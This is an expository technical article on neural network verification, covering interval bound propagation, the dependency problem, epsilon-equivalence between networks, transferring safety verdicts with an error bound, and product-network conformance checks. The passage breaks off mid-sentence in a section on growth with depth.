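# Interval bounds on the distance between neural networks, and why verification results stay inconclusive

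## Neural network verification and interval arithmetic

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input from a given set. Testing cannot do this, because a test covers one input at a time and even a small image has more possible variations than anyone could test. A program that attempts the proof, called a verifier, analyzes the whole set at once. Since 2020, research groups have entered their verifiers in a yearly competition on shared problems, VNN-COMP. The strongest verifier in the 2026 round settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

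Most of these problems concern a single network, such as whether an image classifier keeps its answer when the pixels change slightly, but some involve two. An engineer who shrinks a network to fit on a small device may want to know how far the small version's output can be from the original's in the worst case. Proving this requires a guaranteed bound on the distance between the two outputs. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, gives such bounds with little computation. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes this old technique as a standard tool in the natural sciences for tracking accumulated measurement errors, and dates its arrival in neural network verification to a group of papers from 2018. The bounds are guaranteed to contain the true values, but they are often far too wide.

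### Networks, properties and queries

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer, without loops. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector) and does two things to it. It first applies an affine map, which multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of constants b, the biases. It then applies a simple non-linear function, the activation, to each entry separately. In a ReLU network (the letters stand for "rectified linear unit") the activation is max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If z₀ is the input, a network with L layers computes

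zₖ = max(0, Wₖzₖ₋₁ + bₖ) for k = 1, …, L

and z_L is the output. One entry of a layer is a neuron. Many networks skip the ReLU in the last layer so that their outputs can be negative. Without any ReLUs the whole stack would reduce to a single affine map, and finding its exact range over a box would be easy, so the difficulty of verification comes from the kink at zero.

A claim about a network specifies an input region X, the set of inputs over which the claim must hold, and a property, a condition on the output. X is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. For an image classifier, X might contain every image whose pixels each differ by at most 0.1 from those of a given picture, and the property might be that the correct class keeps the highest score. Equivalently, the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival, must stay positive for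 every rival. The competition also uses ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. For these networks, the region is a range of flight situations, each described by five numbers, and a typical property in Albarghouthi's account is that the network should advise a right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left.

Verifiers attack such a claim from the other side and look for an input that breaks it. With ψ for the property, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the query as

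∃ x ∈ X : ¬ψ(f(x))

or in words, "is there an input in the region whose output violates the property?" If there is one, the query is satisfiable and the tool returns the input as a counterexample. If there is none, the query is unsatisfiable, and that proves the property. Newcomers tend to stumble here, since "satisfiable" sounds like good news and means that the network fails. The competition follows the same convention: its problem files describe the counterexample, so an answer of "unsatisfiable" counts as a proof.

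### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true property given enough time. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes the trade-off between complete and incomplete methods. Complete methods give exact answers but require a lot of computation because they may have to enumerate every case, while incomplete methods can handle larger networks but give looser answers.

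An incomplete method can therefore leave a case unresolved, with neither a proof nor a counterexample. A complete method can also leave a case unresolved if it runs out of time. In the competition's scoring, a correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and an incorrect result loses 150 points.

Most fast methods get their soundness from over-approximation. They compute a set that contains every value the network can produce on the region, and possibly others. If every value in this set satisfies the property, the network does too. If some values violate it, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be unable to produce those values. A violation that no input produces is called a spurious counterexample. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes over-approximation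 as sound but incomplete. This is the usual terminology, but *The Cost of Relaxation* (Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues, 2026) reverses the labels and calls the same kind of method complete but unsound.

### Interval arithmetic

The interval [a, b] stands for all the numbers from a to b. Verification of ReLU networks needs very few rules for calculating with intervals, and Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, give the basic ones:

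- Addition: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- Scaling by a constant k: k·[a, b] = [ka, kb] if k ≥ 0, and [kb, ka] if k < 0
- Subtraction: [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

Scaling an interval by a negative number swaps its ends, because the largest value becomes the smallest. When one interval is subtracted from another, the lower end of the result is the smallest value of the first minus the largest of the second, and the upper end is the largest of the first minus the smallest of the second, so the result covers the worst case in both directions. The ReLU function, max(0, x), never decreases as x grows, so it is enough to apply it to both ends of [a, b], giving [max(0, a), max(0, b)]. These rules assume exact arithmetic, and computer rounding is a separate source of error.

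Interval bound propagation applies these rules to a whole network. It starts from the input box, with a vector l of lower limits and a vector u of upper limits, and computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the output. A neuron's value before the ReLU is a weighted sum. To make the sum as small as possible, each input with a positive weight should sit at its lower limit and each input with a negative weight at its upper limit. So the method splits W into two matrices, W⁺ with the positive entries and W⁻ with the negative ones (each has zeros in the remaining places), and computes

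lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

It then applies the ReLU to both vectors and uses the results as l and u for the next layer. Because each step is sound, the final bounds contain the network's output for every input in the region.

Gowal and colleagues use an equivalent but faster form that describes each interval by its centre μ = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2. An affine layer maps the centre to Wμ + b and the radius to |W|r, where |W| is the matrix of absolute values. This takes two matrix multiplications instead of four, and the complete analysis takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes through the network.

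This speed makes it possible to compute the bounds thousands of times during training. Gowal and colleagues found that the bounds can be quite loose for networks in general, but that a network can adapt during training until they become tight. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval bound propagation as the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for certified training, which aims at provable robustness. These results help little with verifying a network that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

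### One layer by hand

Take a layer with two inputs x₁ and x₂, each in [−1, 1], and two neurons, with

W = [[1, 2], [3, −4]] and b = (−1, 1).

Before the ReLU, the first neuron computes x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 and the second computes 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1. Here W⁺ = [[1, 2], [3, 0]] and W⁻ = [[0, 0], [0, −4]], while l = (−1, −1) and u = (1, 1). The formulas give

lower = (−3, −3) + (0, −4) + (−1, 1) = (−4, −6)

upper = (3, 3) + (0, 4) + (−1, 1) = (2, 8)

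Before the ReLU, the first neuron lies in [−4, 2] and the second in [−6, 8]. After it, the intervals are [0, 2] and [0, 8]. The centre-and-radius form gives the same pre-ReLU bounds, with centres −1 and 1 and radii 3 and 7. (Papamichail and colleagues illustrate the method with this layer, but their bounds, [−5, 3] and [−5, 7], belong to the transposed matrix.) Both neurons are unstable, meaning their input bounds include negative and positive values, so the ReLU is off for some inputs in the region and on for others.

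For one layer, these intervals are as tight as possible. The first neuron reaches 2 at the input (1, 1), and the second reaches 8 at (1, −1). The box made of the two intervals also includes the pair (2, 8), which no input can produce because x₂ would have to be both 1 and −1.

This starts to matter one layer later. Suppose an output neuron adds the two values. Interval addition gives [0, 2] + [0, 8] = [0, 10]. The true maximum is 8. (The sum is a convex function of the inputs, so it peaks at a corner of the square, and the four corners give 2, 8, 0 and 2.) Now consider three claims about this output:

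| Claim about the output | Truth | What the bound [0, 10] settles |
|---|---|---|
| It stays below 11 | True | Proved |
| It stays below 9 | True | Unresolved |
| It stays below 7 | False | Unresolved |

Running the network on the input (1, −1) would show that the third claim is false, but the bound alone does not. The example also contradicts a proposition in *The Cost of Relaxation* that interval bound propagation produces the smallest possible interval around a network's outputs. This is true for one layer but does not always hold from the second layer on.

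### The dependency problem

The excess in the last example comes from the dependency problem, in which interval arithmetic treats two occurrences of the same quantity as if they could vary independently. Both neurons depend on x₂, but the addition rule doesn't account for this.

Paulsen and colleagues have a simpler example, which also happens to be the smallest possible case of comparing two networks. Let f(x) = 2.1x and f′(x) = 2x, with x in [−1, 1]. The range of f is [−2.1, 2.1] and the range of f′ is [−2, 2], and both are exact. Subtracting them gives

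[−2.1, 2.1] − [−2, 2] = [−4.1, 4.1]

For f(x) = 2.1x and f′(x) = 2x with x in [−1, 1], the real difference is 0.1x, which stays within [−0.1, 0.1]. Interval arithmetic gives [−4.1, 4.1], which is 41 times as wide. The upper end, 4.1, comes from subtracting f′ at x = −1 from f at x = 1, although the two functions always receive the same x.

Interval addition is guaranteed to be lossless only when its two operands share no variables, although Paulsen and colleagues describe it as lossless and name subtraction as the rule that can lose accuracy. In Albarghouthi's example, a network computes x + (−x), which is always zero, but for x in [0, 1] interval addition returns [−1, 1].

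The problem also affects margins, which are differences between two outputs of one network. Suppose the two neurons of the worked layer feed two scores. The first score is the sum of both neurons, and the second score is the second neuron alone. Their intervals are [0, 10] and [0, 8], and subtracting them gives a margin in [−8, 10], so these bounds do not rule out the first score falling below the second. But the margin equals the first neuron, which lies in [0, 2], so the first score never falls below the second. Gowal and colleagues avoid this loss by folding the subtraction into the weights of the last affine layer before they compute bounds for it. This removes only the loss from that layer. Losses from earlier layers remain, because the subtraction cannot be carried back through a ReLU in the same way.

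Interval arithmetic's overestimates accumulate in realistic networks. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, measured output widths on six image classifiers of different sizes. On the one with four layers of 1,024 neurons, input intervals only 0.02 wide produced outputs about 1,089 wide on average under plain interval arithmetic. A method that carries formulas through the network instead of bare intervals reduced this to 1.2. In the 2026 competition, Agate, which relied on basic interval bound propagation and repeated splitting of the input region, proved 254 properties, while the winner proved 1,982. Agate was an early implementation that did not run on every problem set, so the gap is not entirely due to intervals, but it is consistent with the width measurements.

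### Comparing two networks

Engineers usually compare two networks because one is a modified version of the other. Pruning removes connections, quantization stores the weights with fewer digits, and retraining adjusts the weights after either step or when new data arrives. Engineers make these changes to save memory and energy, then typically check on test data that accuracy has held up. Paulsen and colleagues point out that this check provides evidence but no guarantee. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) adds the case of student-teacher training, in which one network learns to imitate another.

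Sometimes people change a network to make a computation or an analysis possible at all. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) replaces activation functions with polynomials so that the network can run on encrypted data. This replacement then requires a bound on how far the new network deviates from the original. An analyst may also simplify a network that is too large to verify and study the simpler one in its place.

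In all these cases the property of interest is ε-equivalence. Two networks f and f′ with the same inputs and outputs are ε-equivalent on a region X if

‖f(x) − f′(x)‖ < ε for every x in X.

With a single output, the double bars mean the absolute value. With several outputs, Teuber and colleagues allow any of the usual vector norms. Under the most common choice, the maximum norm, the condition is that every output differs by less than ε. The corresponding query is a search for an input in X where the gap is ε or more. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025), which compares a network with the function it is meant to imitate, however, counts only a gap greater than ε as a violation.

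Until recently, the competition's standard file format, VNN-LIB, allowed only one network per problem, so researchers posed such a query by merging the two networks into one before calling a verifier. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that allows several networks. It also lets the user declare that two networks share a structure and differ only in their weights, as after retraining or quantization, so that a tool can reuse results from one when analysing the other.

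Even with a better format, the problem remains hard. Teuber and colleagues note that deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, the same complexity class as verifying a single network. A violation is quick to check once found, but every known method for ruling out all violations can take exponential time in the worst case. Bounds that are quick to compute are therefore appealing, but loose ones can leave the question undecided. For example, the functions 2.1x and 2x are ε-equivalent on [−1, 1] for ε = 0.5 but not for ε = 0.05. The interval [−4.1, 4.1] for their difference can't settle either case, because it proves equivalence only when ε is larger than 4.1.

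## How an error bound carries a result from one network to another

When a network f is too large to verify, an analyst can verify a smaller network g instead, often a pruned copy of f. *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (2022) found that pruning can also tighten the bounds a verifier computes, and proposed a pruning method designed to leave fewer unstable neurons.

A proof about g is not yet a proof about f. To get from one to the other, the analyst needs a number τ that bounds how far apart the two networks' outputs can be anywhere in the input region X:

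|fₖ(x) − gₖ(x)| ≤ τ for every output k and every x in X.

The bound must be sound. If someone estimates τ by comparing the networks on test inputs, the networks' outputs may differ by more than τ on some untested input, so the argument below fails.

### How far the margin can move

Take an input x with correct class y, and let k be a rival class. The margin of f against this rival is f_y(x) − fₖ(x), and the margin of g is g_y(x) − gₖ(x). Subtracting one from the other and regrouping gives

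(f_y − fₖ) − (g_y − gₖ) = (f_y − g_y) − (fₖ − gₖ).

Each bracket on the right lies between −τ and τ, so the two margins differ by at most 2τ. They differ by exactly 2τ when, for example, the correct class scores τ lower in f than in g and the rival scores τ higher. The same limit applies to the margin against the strongest rival, even if f and g have different strongest rivals.

Now let M_f and M_g be the worst margins of the two networks, meaning the smallest margin against any rival anywhere in X. Since g's margin never falls below M_g, f's margin never falls below M_g − 2τ. And at the input where g does worst, f's margin is at most M_g + 2τ. Together:

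M_g − 2τ ≤ M_f ≤ M_g + 2τ

The factor of 2 appears because the margin involves two outputs. A property that limits a single output, such as keeping a steering angle below some value, needs an allowance of only τ.

### Safe, unsafe or unresolved

Call a network safe if its margin stays positive throughout the region, and unsafe if some input makes it negative. The inequality then allows three verdicts on f:

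- If M_g > 2τ, f is safe.
- If M_g < −2τ, f is unsafe.
- If M_g lies between these values, f is unresolved.

Suppose the outputs of f and g really differ by at most 0.1, and g's worst margin is −0.5. Then f's worst margin is at most −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, so f is unsafe. But suppose that interval arithmetic reports τ as 0.4. This bound is still sound, since a difference of at most 0.1 is also a difference of at most 0.4. The limit on f's worst margin, however, rises to −0.5 + 0.8 = +0.3, and a real violation is left unresolved. The same thing happens to a true property when g's worst margin is +0.5:

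| Worst margin of g | τ | Worst margin of f lies in | Verdict on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.1 | [−0.7, −0.3] | Unsafe |
| −0.5 | 0.4 | [−1.3, 0.3] | Unresolved |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | [0.3, 0.7] | Safe |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | [−0.3, 1.3] | Unresolved |

In both unresolved rows, any τ below 0.25 would have been enough.

### The rule in the literature

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this rule "Pruning-Induced Robustness Transfer" in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Quantum Optimization*. They count a tie between two classes as a violation, so their condition for an unsafe network also includes the case where the worst margin of g equals −2τ.

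They are interested in small networks because of the hardware they use. They translate verification problems into a form suited to Ising machines, which search for the best setting of many two-valued variables called spins, and larger networks quickly need more spins than are available. Even a small ReLU network trained on the Iris flower data needed 198 spins on average when each input could vary by 0.1, and 338 when it could vary by 0.6.

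Li and colleagues compute τ by adding up one term for each layer. Each term is the product of the size of the removed weights, the largest value that can enter the layer, and the most that the later layers of the pruned network can amplify an error. Interval bound propagation or a tighter method gives the limits on the values entering each layer. These are limits on the original network's hidden values, so the analyst still has to propagate bounds through f, although the part of the verification that takes the most computation is done on g.

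The rule also bounds the share of a dataset on which f is robust. Suppose it shows that f is safe on 70 of 100 images and unsafe on 10, and leaves 20 unresolved. Then f is robust on between 70% and 90% of the images. The value of τ can differ from image to image because the hidden values differ.

The paper gives no evidence of how often the rule produces a conclusive result in practice. The experiments in the March 2026 version test the solvers on 100 Iris samples and on 100 samples from make_moons, an artificial dataset with two interlocking crescents. On the Iris ReLU network, the Ising machine found as many vulnerable samples as an exact conventional solver at every perturbation size. But none of these experiments involves a pruned network, and the paper reports no value of τ. The proof doesn't depend on experiments, but whether τ is small enough to be useful is an empirical question,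 and layer-by-layer products of this kind can grow quickly with depth.

### The width of the unresolved band

Even if the analyst knows g's worst margin exactly, the rule leaves f unresolved whenever that margin is between −2τ and 2τ. This range is −0.2 to 0.2 when τ = 0.1, and −0.8 to 0.8 when τ = 0.4. Overestimating τ by some factor widens the range by the same factor.

Usually the analyst doesn't know g's worst margin exactly either. A verifier may return only a lower bound L and an upper bound U on it, so the rule needs L > 2τ for a safe verdict or U < −2τ for an unsafe one. If the true worst margin is 0.5 and τ is 0.1, but the verifier proves only that the margin is at least 0.15, f stays unresolved because 0.15 is below 2τ = 0.2. This second loss, from the verifier's loose bounds, can be large. On the make_moons ReLU network in the paper by Li and colleagues, with inputs varying by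 up to 0.25, exact methods proved 95 of 100 samples robust, while MaxSens, an incomplete method, proved 15. If this network were the stand-in for another, an analyst using MaxSens would miss 80 of the robust samples even if τ were zero.

The choice of stand-in affects both losses, usually in opposite directions. Removing more weights tends to make g easier to verify but also to increase τ. Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023), in *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*, describe the same trade-off for networks that stand in for physical systems. Simple networks are easier to analyse but can give less refined proofs, and it is unclear at the outset which compromise is best for a given problem.

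*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) gives some measured evidence of the gap for pruning. It prunes a ResNet18, a common image classifier, and follows its prediction on one input. The margin before pruning was 2.55. The paper compares this margin with √2 times a bound on the change in the scores. (The factor is √2 instead of 2 because the bound uses the Euclidean norm, which limits the combined change in all the scores.) The comparison ruled out a change of class with up to 10% of the weights removed. The class changed at 17%, so between those levels the prediction held but the bound could not show it. The 10% figure is not a sound guarantee, because the paper estimates the network's sensitivity to its weights numerically. The result also concerns a single input, and a bound that has to cover a whole region will generally be looser.

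Some of the band comes from using a single number for all outputs. If g gives every class a score exactly 1 higher than f does, the smallest sound τ is 1 and the unresolved band runs from −2 to 2, even though the two networks have identical margins and always choose the same class. Bounding the difference between the margins directly gives zero, so every verdict on g carries over to f unchanged.

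### Checking a counterexample on the original

When a verifier finds g unsafe, it normally returns an input that g misclassifies. We can then run f on that input, which takes one forward pass and does not require τ. If f also misclassifies it, f is unsafe.

This check resolves one of the unresolved cases in the table. With a worst margin of −0.5 for g and a reported τ of 0.4, the rule is inconclusive. But the true difference is at most 0.1, so f's margin at g's worst input is at most −0.3, and running f on that input shows the violation. The verifier must return an input close to g's worst one. If it stops at a counterexample where g's margin is only −0.05, f may well classify that input correctly.

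The case with a worst margin of +0.5 has no such remedy, because g has no counterexample to try on f, and no number of successful runs would prove f safe on every input. The analyst has to find a tighter τ or verify f itself. Loose difference bounds are therefore a bigger problem when the property is true.

If f classifies the input correctly, the counterexample is spurious. It shows a real failure of g but not of f. It is tempting to conclude that f is safe, but that doesn't follow, as a small example shows. Let x range over [−1, 1], and let g give the correct class the score 0.05x and its only rival −0.05x. The margin of g is 0.1x, which is worst at x = −1, where it equals −0.1. Now consider two possible originals:

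- f₁ gives the correct class −0.05x and the rival 0.05x, so its margin is −0.1x.
- f₂ gives the correct class 0.05 and the rival −0.05 for every input, so its margin is always 0.1.

f₁ and f₂ each differ from g by at most 0.1 in each score, so τ = 0.1 and the rule leaves both unresolved. Both have a margin of +0.1 at x = −1, so the counterexample is spurious for both. The failed check therefore cannot be used to distinguish f₁, which misclassifies every positive x, from f₂, which classifies every input correctly.

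Over-approximation can also produce spurious counterexamples. In the Iris experiment with inputs varying by up to 0.4, the exact methods found 2 vulnerable samples out of 100, while two incomplete methods, AI2 and MaxSens, reported 3. Li and colleagues attribute the extra one to approximation error. When an analyst runs an over-approximating verifier on a stand-in, a counterexample can be spurious because of the approximation or because the stand-in differs from f. Running the input on f checks for both, since only f's output matters.

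A network can violate a property even when the verifier's first counterexamples are false alarms, as an example in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) shows. The network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output should never fall below −2.5. The verifier first reports a violation that the network does not produce, so the method splits the problem in two. Both parts also give false alarms, so the method splits them into four smaller problems. The verifier proves the property on two of these, raises another false alarm on the third, and finds a real counterexample on the fourth.

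### When only safety carries over

Some methods that use a stand-in can transfer only safe verdicts. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) train a network to imitate the equations of a physical system, then use a solver to prove that its error stays below a fixed bound. They add this error to the network as a disturbance that can take any value up to the bound at any moment. The resulting model can do everything the real system can do, so if the model never reaches a dangerous state, the real system never does either. But if the model does reach one, the cause may be a disturbance that the real system never produces, so this doesn't prove that the real system is unsafe.

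The 2τ rule can transfer both safe and unsafe verdicts because it sets a stricter condition for an unsafe one. In the table's second row, some errors within τ = 0.4 would make f unsafe and others would make it safe, so no verdict follows. With τ = 0.1, every possible error leaves f unsafe. Abate and colleagues show only that some permitted disturbance leads to a dangerous state. To transfer an unsafe verdict by the same reasoning, they would need to show that every permitted disturbance does.

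### Asking directly how far apart two networks are

For ε-equivalence, the difference between the networks is itself the property of interest, and the query is

∃ x ∈ X : |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ ε

Suppose the networks have one output each and a verifier has computed a difference bound [l, u] for f − g. If the interval lies strictly between −ε and ε, no violating input exists, so the query is unsatisfiable and the networks are ε-equivalent. If l ≥ ε or u ≤ −ε, every input in the region is a violation, so the query is satisfiable. In all other cases, the bound does not determine whether a violating input exists.

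A network and its compressed copy rarely differ by more than ε on every input, but a constant shift can cause this. Take f(x) = 2.1x + 1 and g(x) = 2x, with x in [−1, 1] and ε = 0.5. The difference is 0.1x + 1, which lies in [0.9, 1.1], so every input is a counterexample. Subtracting the separate output ranges gives [−1.1, 3.1] − [−2, 2] = [−3.1, 5.1], which leaves the query unresolved.

Even an exact bound can leave a query unresolved. Without the shift, the true range of the difference is [−0.1, 0.1], so the networks are not ε-equivalent for ε = 0.05. A sound bound guarantees only that the difference stays inside the interval, not that it reaches the ends. To disprove equivalence, a verifier that computes [−0.1, 0.1] still has to find an input where the difference exceeds 0.05 in absolute value.

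ReluDiff, the tool by Paulsen and colleagues, reports "verified" if the difference bound is within the limit. Otherwise it runs both networks on a fixed number of sampled inputs and reports "falsified" if their outputs differ by ε or more on any of them. If the samples reveal no violation, the tool divides the region and tries again. It returns "unknown" if it runs out of time or memory before it reaches a verdict.

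*QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) compares a network with a quantized copy. It first runs a fast analysis that can return only "proved" or "unknown", then passes the unknown cases to an exact solver, which settles them if it has enough time. In a small example with nine possible inputs, the largest error of the fully quantized network is 0.067, so it is ε-equivalent to the original for any ε above that. If only the weights are quantized, and the values passed between layers keep full precision, the largest error is 0.04422. For ε = 0.05, only the partly quantized network meets the limit. A difference bound is therefore valid only for the exact version of the network that the analyst compared.

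For classifiers, QEBVerif bounds the change in only one score, that of the class the original network predicts. This is a reasonable way to bound quantization error, but it cannot supply the τ for the 2τ rule, because the margin also depends on a rival class's score, which might change by much more.

People who deploy a classifier often care less about its scores than about whether the new network picks the same class as the old one. Teuber and colleagues call this property Top-1 equivalence, and found that bounding the difference between the networks did not make it easier to prove. The 2τ rule may partly explain this. A difference bound guarantees the same class only at inputs where one network's top score leads by more than 2τ, and a large region usually contains inputs near the boundary between two classes, where the lead is close to zero. Their alternative property requires agreement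 only on inputs that a network classifies with high confidence. Difference bounds do help prove this property. Their tool proved 327% more of the test queries than α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for single networks.

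## Why separately computed ranges overstate the distance

The most direct way to bound the distance between two networks is to compute an output range for each and subtract. An analyst can do this by running any single-network verifier twice. The resulting bound is sound but usually far too wide, and tighter ranges do not solve the problem.

### Subtracting exact ranges

Take f(x) = ReLU(2.1x) and f′(x) = ReLU(2x), with x in [−1, 1]. Paulsen and colleagues get this pair by adding a ReLU to the functions 2.1x and 2x. For x ≤ 0 both outputs are zero, and for positive x they differ by 0.1x, so the true difference lies in [0, 0.1]. The range of f is [0, 2.1] and the range of f′ is [0, 2]. Subtracting them gives

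[0, 2.1] − [0, 2] = [−2, 2.1]

which is 41 times as wide as the true range. The lower end, −2, combines an input where f is zero with the input x = 1, where f′ is 2.

Both ranges are exact here, so even a perfect single-network verifier would lead to the same answer. Proving ε-equivalence by subtracting the ranges [l, u] and [l′, u′] requires both u − l′ and u′ − l to be less than ε. Adding these two conditions shows that the average width of the ranges must be less than ε, however similar the networks are. For example, if a network's output range is 1.2 wide, subtraction cannot show that the network is within 1 of an identical copy.

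Dividing the region into smaller pieces tightens the bound, but slowly. On a piece [a, a + h] with a ≥ 0, the upper end of the subtracted interval is 0.1a + 2.1h. On the last piece, which ends at 1, this equals 0.1 + 2h. Proving ε-equivalence for ε = 0.15, which holds by a comfortable margin, therefore requires h < 0.025, so the positive half of the region needs more than 40 equal pieces. If a network with five inputs needed pieces this small along each one, it would require over 100 million boxes.

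### Merging the networks before the analysis

An obvious remedy for this dependency problem is to build a product network, a single network that takes x once, runs both networks on it and outputs the difference. In the running example, the product network has two hidden neurons, ReLU(2.1x) and ReLU(2x), and an output neuron that subtracts the second from the first.

Merging the networks does not change the result of plain interval bound propagation. The hidden neurons get the intervals [0, 2.1] and [0, 2], and the output neuron subtracts them, giving [−2, 2.1] again. Merging helps only if the analysis tracks how both hidden neurons depend on the same input.

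Symbolic intervals do this by bounding each neuron with expressions in the inputs instead of plain numbers. Without the ReLUs, they would give 2.1x − 2x = 0.1x, and so the exact range. But ReluVal, a single-network verifier that uses symbolic intervals, replaces a neuron's expression with a plain interval whenever the neuron is unstable. Both neurons in the running example are unstable, so the result is again [−2, 2.1].

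Paulsen and colleagues show the same failure on a slightly larger network. It has two inputs, x₁ in [4, 6] and x₂ in [1, 5], two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. They compare it with a copy whose weights are all rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Method | Interval for the difference | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse each network with ReluVal, then subtract | [−25.76, 22.93] | 48.69 |
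| Analyse the product network with ReluVal | [−21.36, 19.13] | 40.49 |

Merging the networks makes the interval only about a sixth narrower, whereas propagating the difference itself from layer to layer gives [−0.53, 6.81].

Nearly all of the product network's interval comes from one unstable neuron in each network. In the original, this neuron computes 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂, which lies in [−2.9, 9.3]. In the rounded copy it computes 2x₁ − 2x₂, which lies in [−2, 10]. ReluVal replaces the two outputs with the plain intervals [0, 9.3] and [0, 10]. The other first-layer neuron is always positive in both networks, so its expression survives. At the output, the bounds are:

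- Original: from −1.2x₁ − 1.1x₂ to −1.1x₁ − x₂ + 19.53
- Rounded copy: from −x₁ − x₂ to −x₁ − x₂ + 20

When ReluVal subtracts one network from the other, the terms in x₁ and x₂ nearly cancel, but the constants do not. These constants, 2.1 × 9.3 = 19.53 and 2 × 10 = 20, are the largest contributions that the unstable neurons can make. The upper end of the difference combines the largest contribution in the original with zero in the copy, which gives 19.53 − 0.1x₁, or at most 19.13. The lower end does the reverse and gives −20 − 0.2x₁ − 0.1x₂. By these formulas, its minimum should be −21.7, but the paper prints −21.36. Both ends overstate the difference because the two neurons are actually large at the same inputs and small at the same inputs.

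### Comparing a network with itself

Paulsen and colleagues also compared networks with identical copies of themselves. They built product networks whose output was f(x) − f(x), which is always zero, and used existing tools to try to prove that it stays below a small ε. ReluVal timed out after several hours. DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier, could not prove it no matter how long it ran. Their tool, ReluDiff, proved it in less than a second for an arbitrarily small ε.

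Comparing a single neuron, ReLU(2x), with itself on [−1, 1] shows the difficulty. The true difference is 0, but plain intervals give [0, 2] − [0, 2] = [−2, 2]. A convex relaxation gives a tighter bound by replacing the bent graph of the ReLU with the triangle between that graph and the straight line joining its two ends, here x + 1. At x = 0 the neuron outputs 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 1. The analysis applies a separate triangle to each copy, so one copy can take the value 1 while the other takes 0, and the bound on the difference is [−1, 1]. The analysis accounts for both copies receiving the same input, but it still allows them to have different approximation errors at that input.

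A single split at x = 0 solves this one-neuron case, since the ReLU is inactive on one side and active on the other. With several inputs, the surface where a neuron switches usually runs diagonally, so some boxes will straddle it however the region is divided. The tool has to keep splitting those boxes until the remaining error is below ε. This probably explains why ReluVal ran out of time, even though it can split the region any number of times.

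### The case for product networks

The product network computes the difference exactly, so any overestimate comes from the analysis. As Paulsen and colleagues acknowledge, an exact method will in principle prove every true bound. The product network is also practical because researchers can reuse verifiers that others have spent years improving.

Habeeb and Prabhakar pursued this idea by turning ε-equivalence, which they call "approximate conformance", into a reachability problem, which means finding which outputs a single transformed network can produce (abstract in the NASA Formal Methods Symposium's *Program for Wednesday, June 5th*, 2024). They compared several reachability tools with other equivalence checkers and reported benefits from their approach, although Teuber and colleagues later found that specialised tools still do better when the two networks have similar weights.

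A related paper extends the construction to networks that control machines. As Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, point out, ε-equivalence is not enough in a control loop. Suppose two copies of a rocket start in the same state with different controllers. The controllers receive the same input at the first step, but their outputs differ slightly, so the rockets reach different states and the controllers receive different inputs at the second step. The paper therefore calls two networks (L, ε)-conformant if

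‖f(x) − f′(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ + ε for all x and x′ in X

where the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of the entries. When x = x′, this says that the outputs differ by at most ε.

To check the condition, Habeeb and colleagues merge the two networks into one that takes both x and x′. For each pair of outputs a and b, they add two neurons that compute ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a). At most one is positive, and their sum is |a − b|. Adding these sums gives the total output distance γ, and the same construction on the inputs gives the input distance δ. If one network has fewer layers, they pad it with neurons that pass their values on unchanged. The merged network outputs δ and γ, and the query is satisfiable if some pair of inputs makes γ ≥ Lδ + ε. If no pair does, the networks are conformant.

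They ran the verifier nnenum on every pair of five rocket-landing controllers, each with 900 to 1,600 hidden neurons. It usually found violations within seconds. Proofs took longer, and in a further test the time to prove conformance grew with the size of the merged network. On eight pairs of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with 100 hidden neurons each, every check took under a second. The results show that merging can work with an off-the-shelf verifier, but the networks have only two or three inputs, and the experiments don't compare the approach with a specialised tool.

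A conformance proof also limits how far the two machines can drift apart. If the machine's next state is Ax + Bu, where x is its state and u the controller's output, the gap after k steps is at most

‖B‖ε(1 − hᵏ)/(1 − h), with h = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L

provided that h is not 1. Habeeb and colleagues tested two models of the rocket, with L = 1 and ε = 2. In one model h is 1.101, and the bound is 3.20 after 10 steps. By the same formula it would reach about 30,000 after 100 steps. In the other, h is 0.901, and the bound is 1.31 after 10 steps and never exceeds about 2.02. The actual gaps were always smaller than the bounds, and the excess was greater when h was above 1.

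### Growth with depth

A similar multiplication takes place from layer to layer inside a network. Consider a layer with two inputs and two neurons and the weights

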